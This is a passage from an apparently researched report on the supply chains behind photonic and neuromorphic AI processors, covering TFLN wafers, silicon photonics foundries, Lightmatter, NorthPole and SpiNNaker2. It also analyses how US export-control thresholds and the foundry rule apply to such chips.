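Q.ANT sells a card that plugs into an ordinary server and works alongside the server's GPUs. The company has installed systems near Munich and at a supercomputing centre in Jülich. In May Q.ANT (2026) named the German cloud provider IONOS as its first commercial customer, and by late November IONOS had begun piloting the processors in its data centres.

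Q.ANT's *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (2026) says that the second generation is more than 50 times faster than the first at multiplying matrices and 25 times faster at running ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network from 2015. The claim of up to 30 times the energy efficiency of conventional processors comes from the company's own tests. In November, its founder, Michael Förtsch, gave a lower figure from a computer simulation, in which adding photonic processors to ordinary ones cut energy use by a factor of four or five. He stressed that nobody had yet shown this on real hardware, according to *Фотонный процессор Q.ANT начал пилотную работу в облаке провайдера* (2026), a Russian news report.

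Q.ANT makes the chips in Stuttgart, where it opened a production line in February 2025 inside an older chip plant belonging to the research institute IMS CHIPS (Q.ANT, 2025). It spent €14 million on tools, less than the price of one EUV machine. The line can process up to 1,000 wafers a year. Clarke, in *Q.ANT opens pilot line for optical processor production*, reports that the line started with 6-inch wafers but its tools can also take 8-inch ones, and that Förtsch thought it could grow to about 10,000 wafers a year.

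Germany's digital ministry (BMDS) gives the line's capacity as 50,000 chips a year, which works out at 50 per wafer. This is consistent with the chip sizes in the brochure, since a 6-inch wafer has room for at most about 80 chips of 218 square millimetres, before losses from edges and defects.

Q.ANT also says it is ready to fill an order for 100,000 processors but is not sure its suppliers could keep up. If each processor needs one chip, that order would take 2,000 wafers, or two years of the Stuttgart line's current capacity. The company would have to expand the line or find another factory. It should be able to find one, because many old plants can run the 90-nanometre process the chips use. Q.ANT also plans to manufacture in the United States, where it opened a headquarters in April (Q.ANT, 2026).

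The source of Q.ANT's wafers is not public. Förtsch has claimed control of the whole chain "from raw material to finished processor", and the brochure mentions a "robust supply chain", but neither names a supplier. Q.ANT's partners in LichtBriQ, a BMBF-funded project that is meant to make German photonics more independent, are research institutions and equipment companies. None of them is known for selling TFLN wafers.

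Q.ANT's early wafers probably came from outside Europe, most likely from NanoLN, unless the company sliced its own films, which it has never claimed to do. It had processed more than 50 wafers by March 2025, and European wafers reached the market only around June of that year. Q.ANT may have switched to Soitec since then. The German ministry says that Q.ANT develops and produces its processors entirely in Germany, which could be true of the chips even if the wafers came from NanoLN in Jinan.

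### What capacity means for a research line

In June 2025 CHIPX, a photonics institute of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, announced that it had completed a TFLN line with a capacity of 12,000 six-inch wafers a year, twelve times that of the Stuttgart line. MERICS's *China positions itself to lead in future technologies like photonic chips*, a comment from a German think tank that studies China, still describes it as a research line. CHIPX described the line as the first of its kind in the world, although Q.ANT had made a similar claim about its own line four months earlier.

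A line's stated capacity is the number of wafers its tools could process if they ran all year on a fixed recipe. Research lines rarely run that way, because engineers stop to change the recipe, repeat single steps and pull wafers out to measure them. Capacity also doesn't measure how many chips work or whether anyone wants to buy them. Q.ANT took more than three years to process its 50 wafers, which would take less than three weeks at its new line's stated capacity. That pace shows how little production experience the company had, but it doesn't show that the stated capacity is false, because most of the work came before the line opened.

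CHIPX's 12,000 wafers would yield about 600,000 chips at Q.ANT's rate of 50 per wafer. No evidence has emerged that CHIPX makes close to that many. Even that output would be small by the standards of ordinary chipmaking, since one of TSMC's largest factories can process 12,000 much bigger wafers in under a week.

The line does show that American controls on chipmaking tools have little effect on photonic chips. MERICS points out that these chips have large features and that China has plenty of the older machines that make them. China also grows the crystals and slices the wafers itself. Washington could not stop a Chinese company from building a processor like Q.ANT's by withholding tools, crystals or wafers, although it might slow one down by restricting the lasers or the fast electronic converters around the chip.

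### Could China withhold the wafers?

China does not appear to control TFLN wafers by name, and its notices on gallium, germanium and indium do not cover them. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the subjects of a large package of controls from October 2026: artificial intelligence, biomedicine, solar panels, drones, tunnel-boring machines and dredgers. RTX blamed "supply consolidation" for American companies' difficulties in getting wafers and did not mention a Chinese licence, though it had every reason to. But control lists are long and often describe items by their performance or purpose, so a broader entry could still cover some wafers. China's ban on dual-use exports to the American military would apply to the wafers only if they counted as dual-use items.

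China could restrict the wafers by adding them to its list of dual-use goods, as it did with indium phosphide. It could also restrict the know-how for making them through its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which covers industrial processes. Trivium's *Rethinking Technology Export Controls* describes a proposal by Chinese government-affiliated researchers to choose technologies for this catalogue by asking whether China leads the world in them, whether foreign buyers could easily get them elsewhere, and whether a restriction would hurt China more than its rivals.

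Ion slicing of lithium niobate might have passed all three tests in 2024, when China had the leading supplier, buyers had few alternatives, and the trade was small. Global Info Research's *Global Lithium Niobate and Lithium Tantalate on Insulator (LNOI and LTOI) Market* estimates world sales of thin-film lithium niobate and lithium tantalate wafers at only $163 million in 2025. Soitec and G&H have since weakened the case, and a catalogue entry would not affect the skills they already have.

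A licence requirement for the wafers themselves could still cause trouble for a year or two. Chip makers tune their designs to the thickness and quality of one supplier's film, so they would have to test another supplier's before switching. Soitec would also need time to replace NanoLN's volumes. The wafers have few buyers and each order specifies the film, so MOFCOM would have a fairly good view of the trade and could easily single out one company.

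A small customer could protect itself by stockpiling wafers, though. They usually come in boxes of 25, so a year's supply for the Stuttgart line at full capacity is 40 boxes, which would fit in a cupboard. HyperLight and other companies that supply data centres would find it much harder to store enough.

### Other materials

Lithium tantalate is the closest substitute. It responds to a voltage about as strongly as lithium niobate, and in 2024 researchers in Switzerland and Shanghai reported in *Nature* that they had used it to build 1-centimetre modulators that need about 2 volts. But its wafers require the same ion slicing, and according to AFR, NanoLN sells them too. The material would help foreign buyers mainly because Soitec already makes lithium tantalate wafers for phone filters and could draw on that experience.

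Manufacturers can grow barium titanate as a film directly on silicon, which avoids ion slicing. Its electro-optic effect is also far stronger than lithium niobate's. La Luce Cristallina (2026), a Texas company, gives a coefficient of up to about 1,300 picometres per volt, some 42 times that of lithium niobate, though this figure is for large single crystals and thin films usually fall short of it. In March 2026 the company began offering an 8-inch wafer for customers to evaluate, and the quantum-computing company PsiQuantum already uses barium titanate in its chips. The material could make NanoLN much less important if the films prove good and cheap enough, but nobody makes them in large volumes yet.

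Indium phosphide modulators are small, fast and well proven in telecom equipment. But indium phosphide is already scarce, and China already restricts it, so it is a poor substitute for buyers who worry that China could restrict lithium niobate.

Silicon is the remaining alternative, but it has almost no electro-optic effect of its own. Engineers compensate by moving electrons into or out of the light's path, or by heating the silicon. Moving electrons is fast, but they absorb some of the light, so its brightness changes along with its phase, which complicates analogue calculations. Heating is more precise, but it takes microseconds and uses power for as long as the setting is held, and the heat can leak into neighbouring parts of the chip. A neural network's weights may stay the same for many calculations, so slow heaters can be good enough. Lightmatter and Lightelligence both built their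 published processors on silicon. Losing access to TFLN wafers would be serious for Q.ANT, but other companies could keep developing photonic computers without them.

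## The foundries that make silicon photonic chips

Ordinary chip factories already work with silicon, so they can make silicon photonic chips with some extra steps and no EUV lithography. A customer that lost its foundry could probably move to another within two years, although only a handful offer silicon photonics in volume. Nearly all of them are in the United States or friendly countries, so the industry looks concentrated enough for export controls, but American rules cover the ordinary electronics in a photonic processor much better than the photonic chips.

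### What a photonics process adds

The foundry starts with a silicon-on-insulator wafer, which has a layer of silicon about 220 nanometres thick on 2 or 3 micrometres of silicon dioxide. The oxide keeps the light in the top layer, as it does in a lithium niobate chip.

*Novel High-Scalability Architecture for Photonic Deep Learning* (2026) describes how a foundry with a 90-nanometre process turned such a wafer into parts for an optical neural network. The foundry etched the silicon into waveguides, thin strips that carry light around the chip. It shaped some of the waveguides into small rings and implanted impurities in them to make modulators. It then grew germanium beside each ring to make a photodetector, and added metal contacts. Many processes also put tiny heaters above the waveguides to adjust the phase of the light.

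Electronics factories already etch, implant and deposit metal. They have less practice at growing germanium, making waveguide walls smooth enough not to scatter light, and testing chips optically. They also have to get light into the chip from a fibre. GlobalFoundries etches V-shaped grooves that hold each fibre in line with a waveguide (SemiAnalysis, *GlobalFoundries Is A Leading-Edge Foundry Despite Claims Otherwise*, 2021). This avoids the slow search for the best position for each fibre, which many transceiver makers still carry out.

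Older lithography is good enough because waveguides cannot shrink the way transistors do. Silicon has a refractive index of about 3.5, so light with a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres in air has a wavelength inside silicon of

$$\frac{\lambda}{n} \approx \frac{1.55\ \text{micrometres}}{3.5} \approx 0.44\ \text{micrometres}$$

Designers make waveguides about half a micrometre wide because most of the light would spread into the surrounding glass if they were much narrower. A sample from the French research institute CEA-Leti measured 513 nanometres, according to *High-Speed Non-Volatile Barium Titanate Field Programmable Photonic Gate Array* (2026).

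Making the dimensions precise is harder. The silicon in the same sample was about 243 nanometres thick, although the process nominally uses a 220-nanometre layer. In a ring modulator, a dimensional error of one nanometre can shift the wavelength the ring responds to by roughly a nanometre, which may be enough to mix up neighbouring channels. Heaters can correct this, but they use power. Newer factories with 300 mm wafers usually control dimensions better, which is one reason foundries are moving to them.

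### Who makes them

| Organisation | Location of photonics lines | Wafer size | Owner | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | United States, Singapore | 300 mm and 200 mm | Listed American company; Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala is the largest shareholder | Volume |
| Tower | United States, Israel, Japan | 200 mm and 300 mm | Listed Israeli company | Volume |
| TSMC | Taiwan | 300 mm | Listed Taiwanese company | Volume, mainly for co-packaged optics |
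| STMicroelectronics | France | 300 mm | Listed; the French and Italian states hold a stake | New volume process, announced in 2025 |
| imec | Belgium | 200 mm and 300 mm | Non-profit research institute | Prototypes and small series |
| AIM Photonics | United States | 300 mm | Institute with federal and New York State funding | Prototypes |
| CUMEC and other Chinese lines | China | Mostly 200 mm | Mostly state-backed | Prototypes; volumes unclear |

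The American company GlobalFoundries bought Advanced Micro Foundry (AMF) of Singapore in November 2025 for $453 million in cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tower Semiconductor revives shuttered Panasonic-era fab in $3 billion Japan photonics expansion*. A*STAR, Singapore's state research agency, began its silicon photonics programme in 2007 and spun off AMF in 2017.

Kevin Soukup, who runs GlobalFoundries' photonics business, expects the purchase to make it the largest "pure-play" silicon photonics foundry by revenue (Soukup, in *Light-speed ambition*). Singapore's competition regulator still cleared the deal in April, finding that the two companies had a low combined market share and that customers could turn to several other suppliers (CCS, 2026). Both claims may be true, since the regulator considered only foundry services for plug-in transceivers, and "pure-play" may leave out some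 large competitors. Comparable market shares are not public, so a Herfindahl-Hirschman index can't be calculated reliably.

Tower's photonics revenue more than doubled in 2025, to $228 million. Its largest customers have contracted for $1.3 billion of photonics in 2027 and paid $290 million in advance. TelecomLead's *Tower Semiconductor accelerates AI chip boom with record revenue* reports that Tower wants more than five times its late-2025 photonics capacity by December 2026. A start-up designing photonic processors would compete with the data-centre industry for foundry capacity, as it does for lasers.

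Chinese companies and researchers still use foreign foundries. Innolight builds modules on Tower's process, although it has every reason to want a domestic supplier. *Towards Terabit/λ/s Multidimensional Silicon Photonic Engine* (2026), which had funding from Guangdong province, describes a chip made in a shared production run at AMF and tested alongside lithium niobate modulators from a Chinese supplier. A research team may simply prefer a process it knows, so Innolight's choice is better evidence that Chinese lines could not yet match Tower in volume or quality when the company picked a foundry.

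China has some power over who owns these foundries. Intel agreed to buy Tower for $5.4 billion in 2022 but abandoned the deal a year later because Chinese regulators had not approved it. Intel paid Tower a $353 million termination fee.

### What goes into Lightmatter's processor

Lightmatter described its processor in *Nature* in April 2025. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* says the package contains six chips, with 50 billion transistors and about a million photonic components. Four are photonic cores that each multiply by a 128 × 128 matrix, leaving two for electronic control. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) say in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* that the control logic uses a 12-nanometre process. They work for a rival, Lightelligence, but have no obvious reason to get this wrong.

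Lightmatter does not name the foundry. It was probably GlobalFoundries, which according to SemiAnalysis made both the photonic and the control chips for an earlier version. GlobalFoundries' most advanced process is a 12-nanometre one.

| Input | Likely source | Governments that could stop it | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon-on-insulator wafers | Soitec, Shin-Etsu | France, Japan | Other producers, including one in China |
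| Four photonic chips | GlobalFoundries | United States | Tower, TSMC and others, after a redesign |
| Two 12-nanometre control chips | GlobalFoundries | United States | TSMC, Samsung; SMIC in China |
| Laser light, 1.6 watts | American and Japanese laser makers | United States, Japan; China through indium phosphide | Few for powerful lasers |
| Stacking and packaging | GlobalFoundries or a specialist such as Amkor | United States and the countries with packaging plants | TSMC, ASE |
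| Two host processors per server | Intel | United States | AMD, Arm-based processors |

The American government could block most of the supplies on this list by itself. This doesn't threaten Lightmatter, which is American, but a foreign company with a similar design and suppliers would be vulnerable.

The processor performs 65.5 trillion operations a second. Each multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations, so the cores must run through their matrices 500 million times a second:

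$$4 \times 128 \times 128 \times 2 \times 500{,}000{,}000 \approx 65.5\ \text{trillion}$$

An H100 performs about 15 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the photonic chip. It also performs more per watt, roughly 1.4 trillion against 0.8 trillion, though the number formats differ and the H100 uses a newer process. The title of Dumé (2025), *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, is therefore fair for accuracy but not for speed on neural networks.

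Photonic computing would currently need a lot of foundry capacity. Dumé reports that each core measures 14 by 24.96 millimetres, so a 300 mm wafer fits about 165 of them. That is enough for 41 processors, which together do less arithmetic than three H100s. Matching 100,000 H100s would take about 37,000 photonic wafers even if every chip worked, compared with roughly 1,600 wafers for the H100s. Lightmatter's team thinks that one chip could hold a 512 × 512 array, with 16 times as many multipliers, which would close much of the gap. Until someone builds such a chip, a lack of foundry capacity alone could constrain a large photonic data centre.

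The control chips need a fairly advanced foundry, but not the most advanced kind. Factories can make 12-nanometre chips without EUV. Lightelligence's processor uses a 28-nanometre control chip, a generation that Chinese foundries make in large quantities. But that processor solves optimisation problems using lists of ones and zeros, whereas Lightmatter's runs standard image and language models, so 28 nanometres may not be enough for AI.

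Better photonic processors may also need better electronics. Lightmatter's processor uses 78 watts of electrical power and only 1.6 watts of light. Beating a GPU on energy efficiency therefore requires better converters and control logic, most obviously by moving them to a newer manufacturing process. That would increase dependence on TSMC, which photonic computing might seem to avoid.

### Moving a design or converting a factory

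A photonic design does not transfer directly between foundries. The silicon may have a different thickness, and the detectors and heaters behave differently. Engineers have to redraw the chip using the new foundry's process design kit, order a test run, measure the results and correct their mistakes, then test the packaged product again.

Companies rarely publish how long this move takes. If the redesign takes four months and the design needs two six-month test runs, volume production could start after 16 months. Twenty engineers at $250,000 a year would cost about $6.7 million over that time, and two sets of masks might add another million. Moving the 12-nanometre control chips would probably cost several times more. The delay would be a bigger problem than the expense for a company like Lightmatter, which has raised $850 million according to its *Building What Comes Next*.

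Customers can shorten the delay by preparing a second foundry in advance. In CCS's *Acquisition by GlobalFoundries Singapore Pte. Ltd. of Advanced Micro Foundry Pte. Ltd* (2026), the merging companies argue that using several foundries is common and that customers can switch "during the initial engagement process". But they wanted their merger approved, and switching is easier before a customer has committed to a foundry. According to SemiAnalysis' *GlobalFoundries Fotonix*, though, Cisco added GlobalFoundries while using TSMC for some of its photonics, and Cisco and GlobalFoundries developed a custom design kit.

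Photonic AI hardware as a whole doesn't depend on one foundry. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* describes a chip made on imec's process and controlled by an electronic board that anyone can buy. But a prototype needs only a few wafers, and imec could not replace Tower or GlobalFoundries for volume production.

A foundry owner that already has a working process can add capacity in about the time a redesign takes. Tower is converting a factory in Arai, Japan, that has been idle since July 2022. It announced the plan in July 2026 and expects the factory to be ready for production on 300 mm wafers in the last quarter of 2027, about 16 months later. Tower can move staff and process recipes from its operating photonics plant in the neighbouring prefecture. Construction problems or late equipment could still delay production.

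The cost depends mostly on scale. Q.ANT spent €14 million on tools for its small line in Stuttgart. Tower plans to spend about $3 billion of its own money and $1 billion in Japanese grants, according to I-Connect007, but this includes a second new factory for which Tower has not signed final agreements. The grants come with conditions that give Japan's government some say over the plants.

A country without an established process would need longer. Singapore took a decade to go from a research programme to a commercial foundry, although it was not in a hurry. China already has trained engineers, pilot lines and a large transceiver industry. If Tower stopped supplying Innolight, Chinese lines might take two or three years to replace it, and American data centres would be short of modules in the meantime.

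### What the export rules reach

The foundry rule of January 2025 applies to logic chips made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar transistors, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*. It covers Lightmatter's 12-nanometre control chips but not a photonic core made on a 90-nanometre process with planar transistors.

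It was unclear for a while whether the rule still applied. Part of it builds on a broader AI export rule that the Trump administration stopped enforcing in May 2025, and the House Select Committee on China (2026) asked the bureau in August to confirm that foundries still had to comply. The law firm Miller & Chevalier considered the rule still in effect in its *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). In a Federal Register notice that took effect in April, the bureau had also extended the deadline for chip designers to apply for approved status to 31 December 2026, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had abandoned the rule.

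The performance threshold for AI chips could cover a photonic processor however it is manufactured. If Lightmatter's processor counts as 16-bit, its total processing performance is about 1,050, far below the main threshold of 4,800. A successor five times as fast would exceed that threshold. But the rule describes chips with digital processing units, so a lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover multiplication done with light.

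The House Select Committee on China's *Letter to Secretary of Commerce Encouraging Restrictions of Advanced Photonic Semiconductor Technology* (2024) warned that photonic chips could make the 2022 export controls irrelevant, citing experts who expected a thousandfold gain in speed. Lightmatter's results fall far short of that. The committee's leaders also asked the Commerce Department to consider adding silicon photonics equipment and products to its control list by name, according to The Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar*. The department does not appear to have done so.

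Existing export controls on chipmaking tools mostly concern advanced electronics. They can affect a photonics line if it uses immersion lithography, a more precise method that the Netherlands also restricts, or if its owner is on the US Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence for American goods. Otherwise, the owner of a 90-nanometre line can buy most of its equipment freely, often second-hand.

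A photonics foundry would have one advantage as a checkpoint, because it could tell a computing chip from a transceiver by its design. A photonic core has a grid of thousands of modulators, while a transceiver chip might have eight. A foundry may struggle to tell from a digital design how fast the finished chip will be. TSMC made about $500 million of wafers for the Chinese designer Sophgo, which diverted them to Huawei, according to the House committee.

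The current rule would not require the foundry to check a photonic processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose process generation and transistor count as its tests because foundries and packagers can verify them, but a photonic core can do a lot of arithmetic with a small number of old transistors. A rule for photonic processors would have to count the modulators and measure how fast they run.

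## Neuromorphic chips: ordinary foundries and special memory

Neuromorphic chips add few new chokepoints, because most of them are ordinary silicon and none of the leading ones needs special memory materials. Some designs avoid an existing chokepoint, high-bandwidth memory. American export rules fit this hardware poorly because the government wrote them with GPUs in mind.

### Who makes the leading chips

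| Chip | Designer | Manufacturer and process | Could China make a version itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | Intel | Intel, 7-nanometre generation (now called Intel 4) | Perhaps, at high cost |
| NorthPole | IBM | GlobalFoundries, 12 nanometres | Probably, at SMIC |
| SpiNNaker2 | Dresden University of Technology and University of Manchester | GlobalFoundries, 22 nanometres | Yes, after a redesign |
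| Darwin3 | Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab | Laid out for GlobalFoundries, 22 nanometres | Yes, after a redesign |

NorthPole does not use spikes, but like neuromorphic chips, it keeps its memory beside its computing units. Only Loihi 2 needs a process that uses EUV lithography. *Darwin3* (2023) compares 14 neuromorphic chips, and all except Intel's two use 22-nanometre or older processes.

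China's largest foundry, SMIC, began making 14-nanometre chips in 2019 and has since made chips of roughly the 7-nanometre generation without EUV lithography. Chinese foundries also have plenty of 28-nanometre capacity. Darwin3's designers nevertheless prepared their layout for GlobalFoundries, an American company.

SpiNNaker2's designers may have chosen its manufacturing process for the type of transistor it offers. *Low-Power Low-Latency Keyword Spotting and Adaptive Control with a SpiNNaker 2 Prototype* (2020) identifies the process as 22FDX, which places the transistors on a thin layer of silicon above an insulator. A voltage applied underneath can speed them up or reduce the current they leak. A version of the chip for an ordinary Chinese process would lose this control and probably use more power.

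The US government could therefore inconvenience Darwin3's designers by stopping GlobalFoundries from working for them, but it could not end the project. The team wrote the whole design in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and software can convert that code into a layout for another foundry. The team would still need new masks and tests, but would not have to redraw each part by hand, the way photonic designers often do.

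### Replacing high-bandwidth memory with more silicon

A GPU keeps a large model in high-bandwidth memory and fetches the weights as it needs them. NorthPole keeps all the weights on the chip, in ordinary static memory made of transistors, so a company using it does not need to buy high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron to store them.

Each NorthPole chip has only 224 megabytes of memory, so IBM has to spread a language model across many chips, which takes a great deal of silicon. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) used 84 chips for a model with 8 billion parameters, which would fit in the memory of a single H100. A model with 120 billion parameters would take 440 chips in two racks.

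A 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 65 chips of NorthPole's size, so the smaller model needs chips from more than one wafer even if every chip works. With that many chips, the model gives each of 28 simultaneous users a new token, a word or part of a word, every 2.8 milliseconds. NorthPole runs models only after IBM has trained them on other hardware.

SpiNNaker2 uses external LPDDR4 memory, the type found in phones. Many companies make it, including CXMT in China, so a government could not easily withhold it.

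### Storing a weight as a resistance

Special memory could save much of this silicon. Static memory normally uses six transistors for each bit, so an 8-bit weight takes 48. A resistive device can store a weight as its conductance, $G$, which is how easily current flows through it. Applying a voltage $V$ produces a current $GV$, which is already a multiplication. If many devices feed the same wire, their currents add up:

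$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i$$

The array therefore multiplies a list of inputs by a matrix of weights without moving the weights. The result is analogue, with the same noise and conversion problems as in a photonic computer.

| Memory | How it stores a value | Main added materials | Manufacturers with a suitable process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistive | A voltage forms or breaks a thin conducting path through an oxide | Hafnium oxide or tantalum oxide | TSMC, SkyWater, SMIC |
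| Phase-change | Heat switches an alloy between a crystal that conducts well and a glass that conducts badly | Germanium, antimony and tellurium | STMicroelectronics, Samsung |
| Magnetic | A current sets two magnetic layers to point the same way or opposite ways, which changes the resistance between them | Cobalt, iron, boron and magnesium oxide | TSMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries |

Manufacturers add resistive, phase-change and magnetic memory among the metal layers above the transistors, usually with only a few extra masks. Resistive memory is the easiest for an ordinary factory to adopt because it can use hafnium oxide, which chipmakers have used in transistors for almost twenty years. SMIC produced samples for the American company Crossbar in 2017. Resistive and phase-change devices can hold intermediate values, whereas a magnetic device normally stores a single bit.

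Phase-change memory looks vulnerable at first, because Chinese exporters need licences for all three elements in its usual alloy. But a film 50 nanometres thick, covering a whole 300 mm wafer, weighs only

$$707\ \text{cm}^2 \times 0.000005\ \text{cm} \times 6\ \text{g/cm}^3 \approx 0.02\ \text{g}$$

Even if the factory wasted nine-tenths of the alloy, 100,000 wafers would take about 21 kg. A small stockpile would last for years.

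Deposition tools for magnetic memory are a more serious concern. The magnesium oxide layer is about a nanometre thick, and a machine has to deposit it within a stack of twenty or more films without letting in air. Applied Materials in the United States and Canon Anelva, Tokyo Electron and Ulvac in Japan are among the few suppliers. The United States and Japan could together slow a Chinese magnetic-memory line, although its owner could choose resistive memory instead.

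Special memory does not look like a chokepoint today, because there are several foundries and three competing technologies. Even with several foundries, a company that owned an essential patent could charge for its use or block sales in some countries. A government would find patents hard to use for export control, because they do not stop a factory in a country that won't enforce them.

### NorthPole under the performance thresholds

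The American control list has a separate entry for AI chips, numbered 3A090. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the official online text as of August 2026, gives the exact formula for total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform each second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because datasheets usually count the multiplication and the addition separately. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest score is the one used.

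DeBole and colleagues report 60,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second for a rack of 288 NorthPole chips, or about 208 trillion per chip. If IBM counted in the usual way, the score for one chip is

$$208 \times 8 \approx 1{,}670$$

The rack's 4-bit figure of 115,000 trillion works out to just under 1,600 per chip. The lowest threshold in the entry is 1,600, so whether NorthPole reaches it depends on how IBM rounded its figures.

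NorthPole would also have to meet a density threshold. Its area is 800 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 2.1. If IBM counted each multiply-accumulate as one operation, both scores would double.

| Part of entry 3A090 | TPP | Performance density | NorthPole, usual counting (1,670 and 2.1) | NorthPole, doubled (3,330 and 4.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any | No | No |
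| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | No | No |
| b.1 | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | No | Yes |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | No | Yes |

By the usual count, NorthPole needs no licence as an AI chip. A version 44% faster would meet b.1 and need a licence for China, the United Arab Emirates and other countries. NorthPole also has some 16-bit arithmetic, and the rule adds up all the processing units on a chip, so its true score could be somewhat higher.

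The thresholds apply to individual chips. A rack of NorthPoles has a combined score of 480,000, about the same as 30 H100s, but the entry for AI computers covers the rack only if one of its chips exceeds a threshold. An older entry adds up the performance of a whole computer, but it counts 64-bit arithmetic, which AI chips like NorthPole do not use.

### NorthPole under the foundry rule

The foundry rule is stricter for NorthPole. Because the chip uses a 12-nanometre process, GlobalFoundries must presume that it is a controlled AI chip. IBM could rebut that presumption by attesting to the chip's performance, if the bureau has approved IBM as a designer. Otherwise, under the August text, GlobalFoundries could do the packaging itself outside China and certify that the chip, which has 22 billion transistors, has fewer than 30 billion.

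The foundry may not know how many transistors the chip has, so the rule lets it estimate the number by multiplying the chip's area by the maximum number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. For NorthPole, this estimate stays below 30 billion only if the process can fit fewer than 37.5 million transistors per square millimetre. If it can fit more, the foundry has to estimate the number from the design file.

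The Bureau of Industry and Security previously told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It lowered the transistor limit after concluding that smaller chips could also exceed the performance thresholds. Chips without high-bandwidth memory have a higher limit of 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no separate figure for 2028.

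Transistor counts are a poor guide to performance when much of the chip is memory. At six transistors per bit, NorthPole's 224 megabytes use about 11 billion transistors, half of its total. A transistor count would understate the performance of a chip with resistive memory, which could hold the same weights with far fewer transistors and still do a lot of arithmetic. The foundry rule would not apply to such a chip if it used a 22-nanometre process with flat transistors.

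### Where the formulas stop working

SpiNNaker2 contains both ordinary multiply-accumulate units and processors that simulate spiking neurons. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) gives it up to 4.5 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a score of 36, less than 1% of the 4,800 threshold. The same chip handles over 1.8 billion synaptic events a second, each of which delivers a spike across one connection. If each event counted as an 8-bit multiply-accumulate, the score would be only

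$$2 \times 0.0018 \times 8 \approx 0.03$$

But a spike is all-or-nothing, so the chip only has to add a stored weight, not multiply. It isn't clear how the formula would score a chip that only adds. A low score is also a poor guide to how useful the chip is on sparse signals.

Performance density is the score divided by the area of the dies that use non-planar transistors, the upright kind found in advanced processes. SpiNNaker2's transistors are flat, so that area is zero and the density is undefined. A lawyer would probably conclude that the density test does not apply, leaving only the 4,800 threshold.

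The formula can exaggerate the density of a product that combines old and new dies. Suppose Lightmatter doubled the speed of its photonic processor, giving it a score of about 2,100, and its advanced control chips had a total area of 300 square millimetres. Dividing the score by that area would give a density of 7, enough to meet the strict a.2 threshold. Including the area of the four photonic cores would lower the density to about 1.2, below every density threshold.

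Analogue chips are also hard to classify. The phrase "digital processing units" might exclude them, as it might exclude photonic processors, although entry 3A090 lists neural processors and in-memory processors among its examples. A weight stored as a conductance has no bit length, although a regulator could use the bit length of the input converter. Another entry covers chips that combine conversion with processing if an 8-bit converter takes more than 1.3 billion samples a second. This limit applies to each channel separately unless several take turns sampling the same signal, so the entry might not cover a chip with thousands of slower converters.

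The American list also has an entry for "neural computers", with no performance threshold. It describes hardware that imitates neurons and can change the strength and number of its connections in response to earlier data. Loihi 2 seems to fit because it can learn on the chip. NorthPole probably does not, since its weights stay fixed while it runs, even though it is much better than Loihi 2 at running language models. The EU's dual-use list has the same entry.

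Besides neural computers, the list covers "optical computers" whose logic uses directly coupled optical devices. Lightmatter's processor converts the light back into electrical signals after each multiplication, so it may fall outside this definition.

Regulators have tried to describe this kind of hardware before. A 2001 copy of the control list, hosted on cr.yp.to, names "neural network integrated circuits" but covers them only if they can operate at extreme temperatures. The same entry in the August 2026 text no longer names them.

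### Are older processes good enough?

Neuromorphic designers have generally moved to newer processes when they could. Intel went from 14 nanometres for the first Loihi to the 7-nanometre generation for Loihi 2, and nearly halved the chip's area. *SpiNNaker 2* (Mayr, Höppner and Furber, 2019) describes a plan to replace a million-core machine built on a 130-nanometre process with a ten-million-core machine at 22 nanometres, but the large machine in *SpiNNaker2* (2024) had five million cores. That would take about 33,000 chips, whose combined processing score equals that of only about 75 H100s.

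NorthPole is the best evidence that a good design can make up for an older process. In IBM's tests it processed 571 images per joule, compared with 116 for the 4-nanometre H100, according to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024). It was also 1.5 times as efficient as a 7-nanometre Qualcomm chip. But image recognition suits NorthPole because the whole model can fit in its memory, so the result does not show that it would have the same advantage on a large language model.

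Competitors can also make similar designs on better processes. *半導体プロセスの新たな覇権! インテルのDNNプロセッサーはAMDやMetaを凌駕する配線密度と演算密度* (大原, 2026) describes two Intel research chips that place memory close to computation and use Intel 18A, one of the most advanced processes. One performs 147 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with at most 2.7 trillion for SpiNNaker2. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the process, since Intel's figure is for an accelerator and SpiNNaker2's is for a complete chip. But it suggests that neuromorphic companies competing for large AI workloads would still want to use foundries with EUV machines.

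Memory weakens this argument somewhat, because static memory cells have almost stopped shrinking in the newest processes. A chip that is half memory therefore gains less from those processes than a GPU does. Intel's other research chip stacks two layers of silicon to bring memory closer to its processors, which reduces the need for smaller transistors but requires very precise bonding equipment.

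A country without EUV could also accept lower efficiency and make more chips. Matching the combined processing score of 100,000 H100s would take about 950,000 NorthPoles, or 14,600 wafers if every chip worked. The H100s need only a ninth as many wafers, but Lightmatter's current photonic design would take more than twice as many. SMIC could plausibly make the NorthPoles over time, but the machines would only run models, and training a frontier model would still require GPUs or similar chips.

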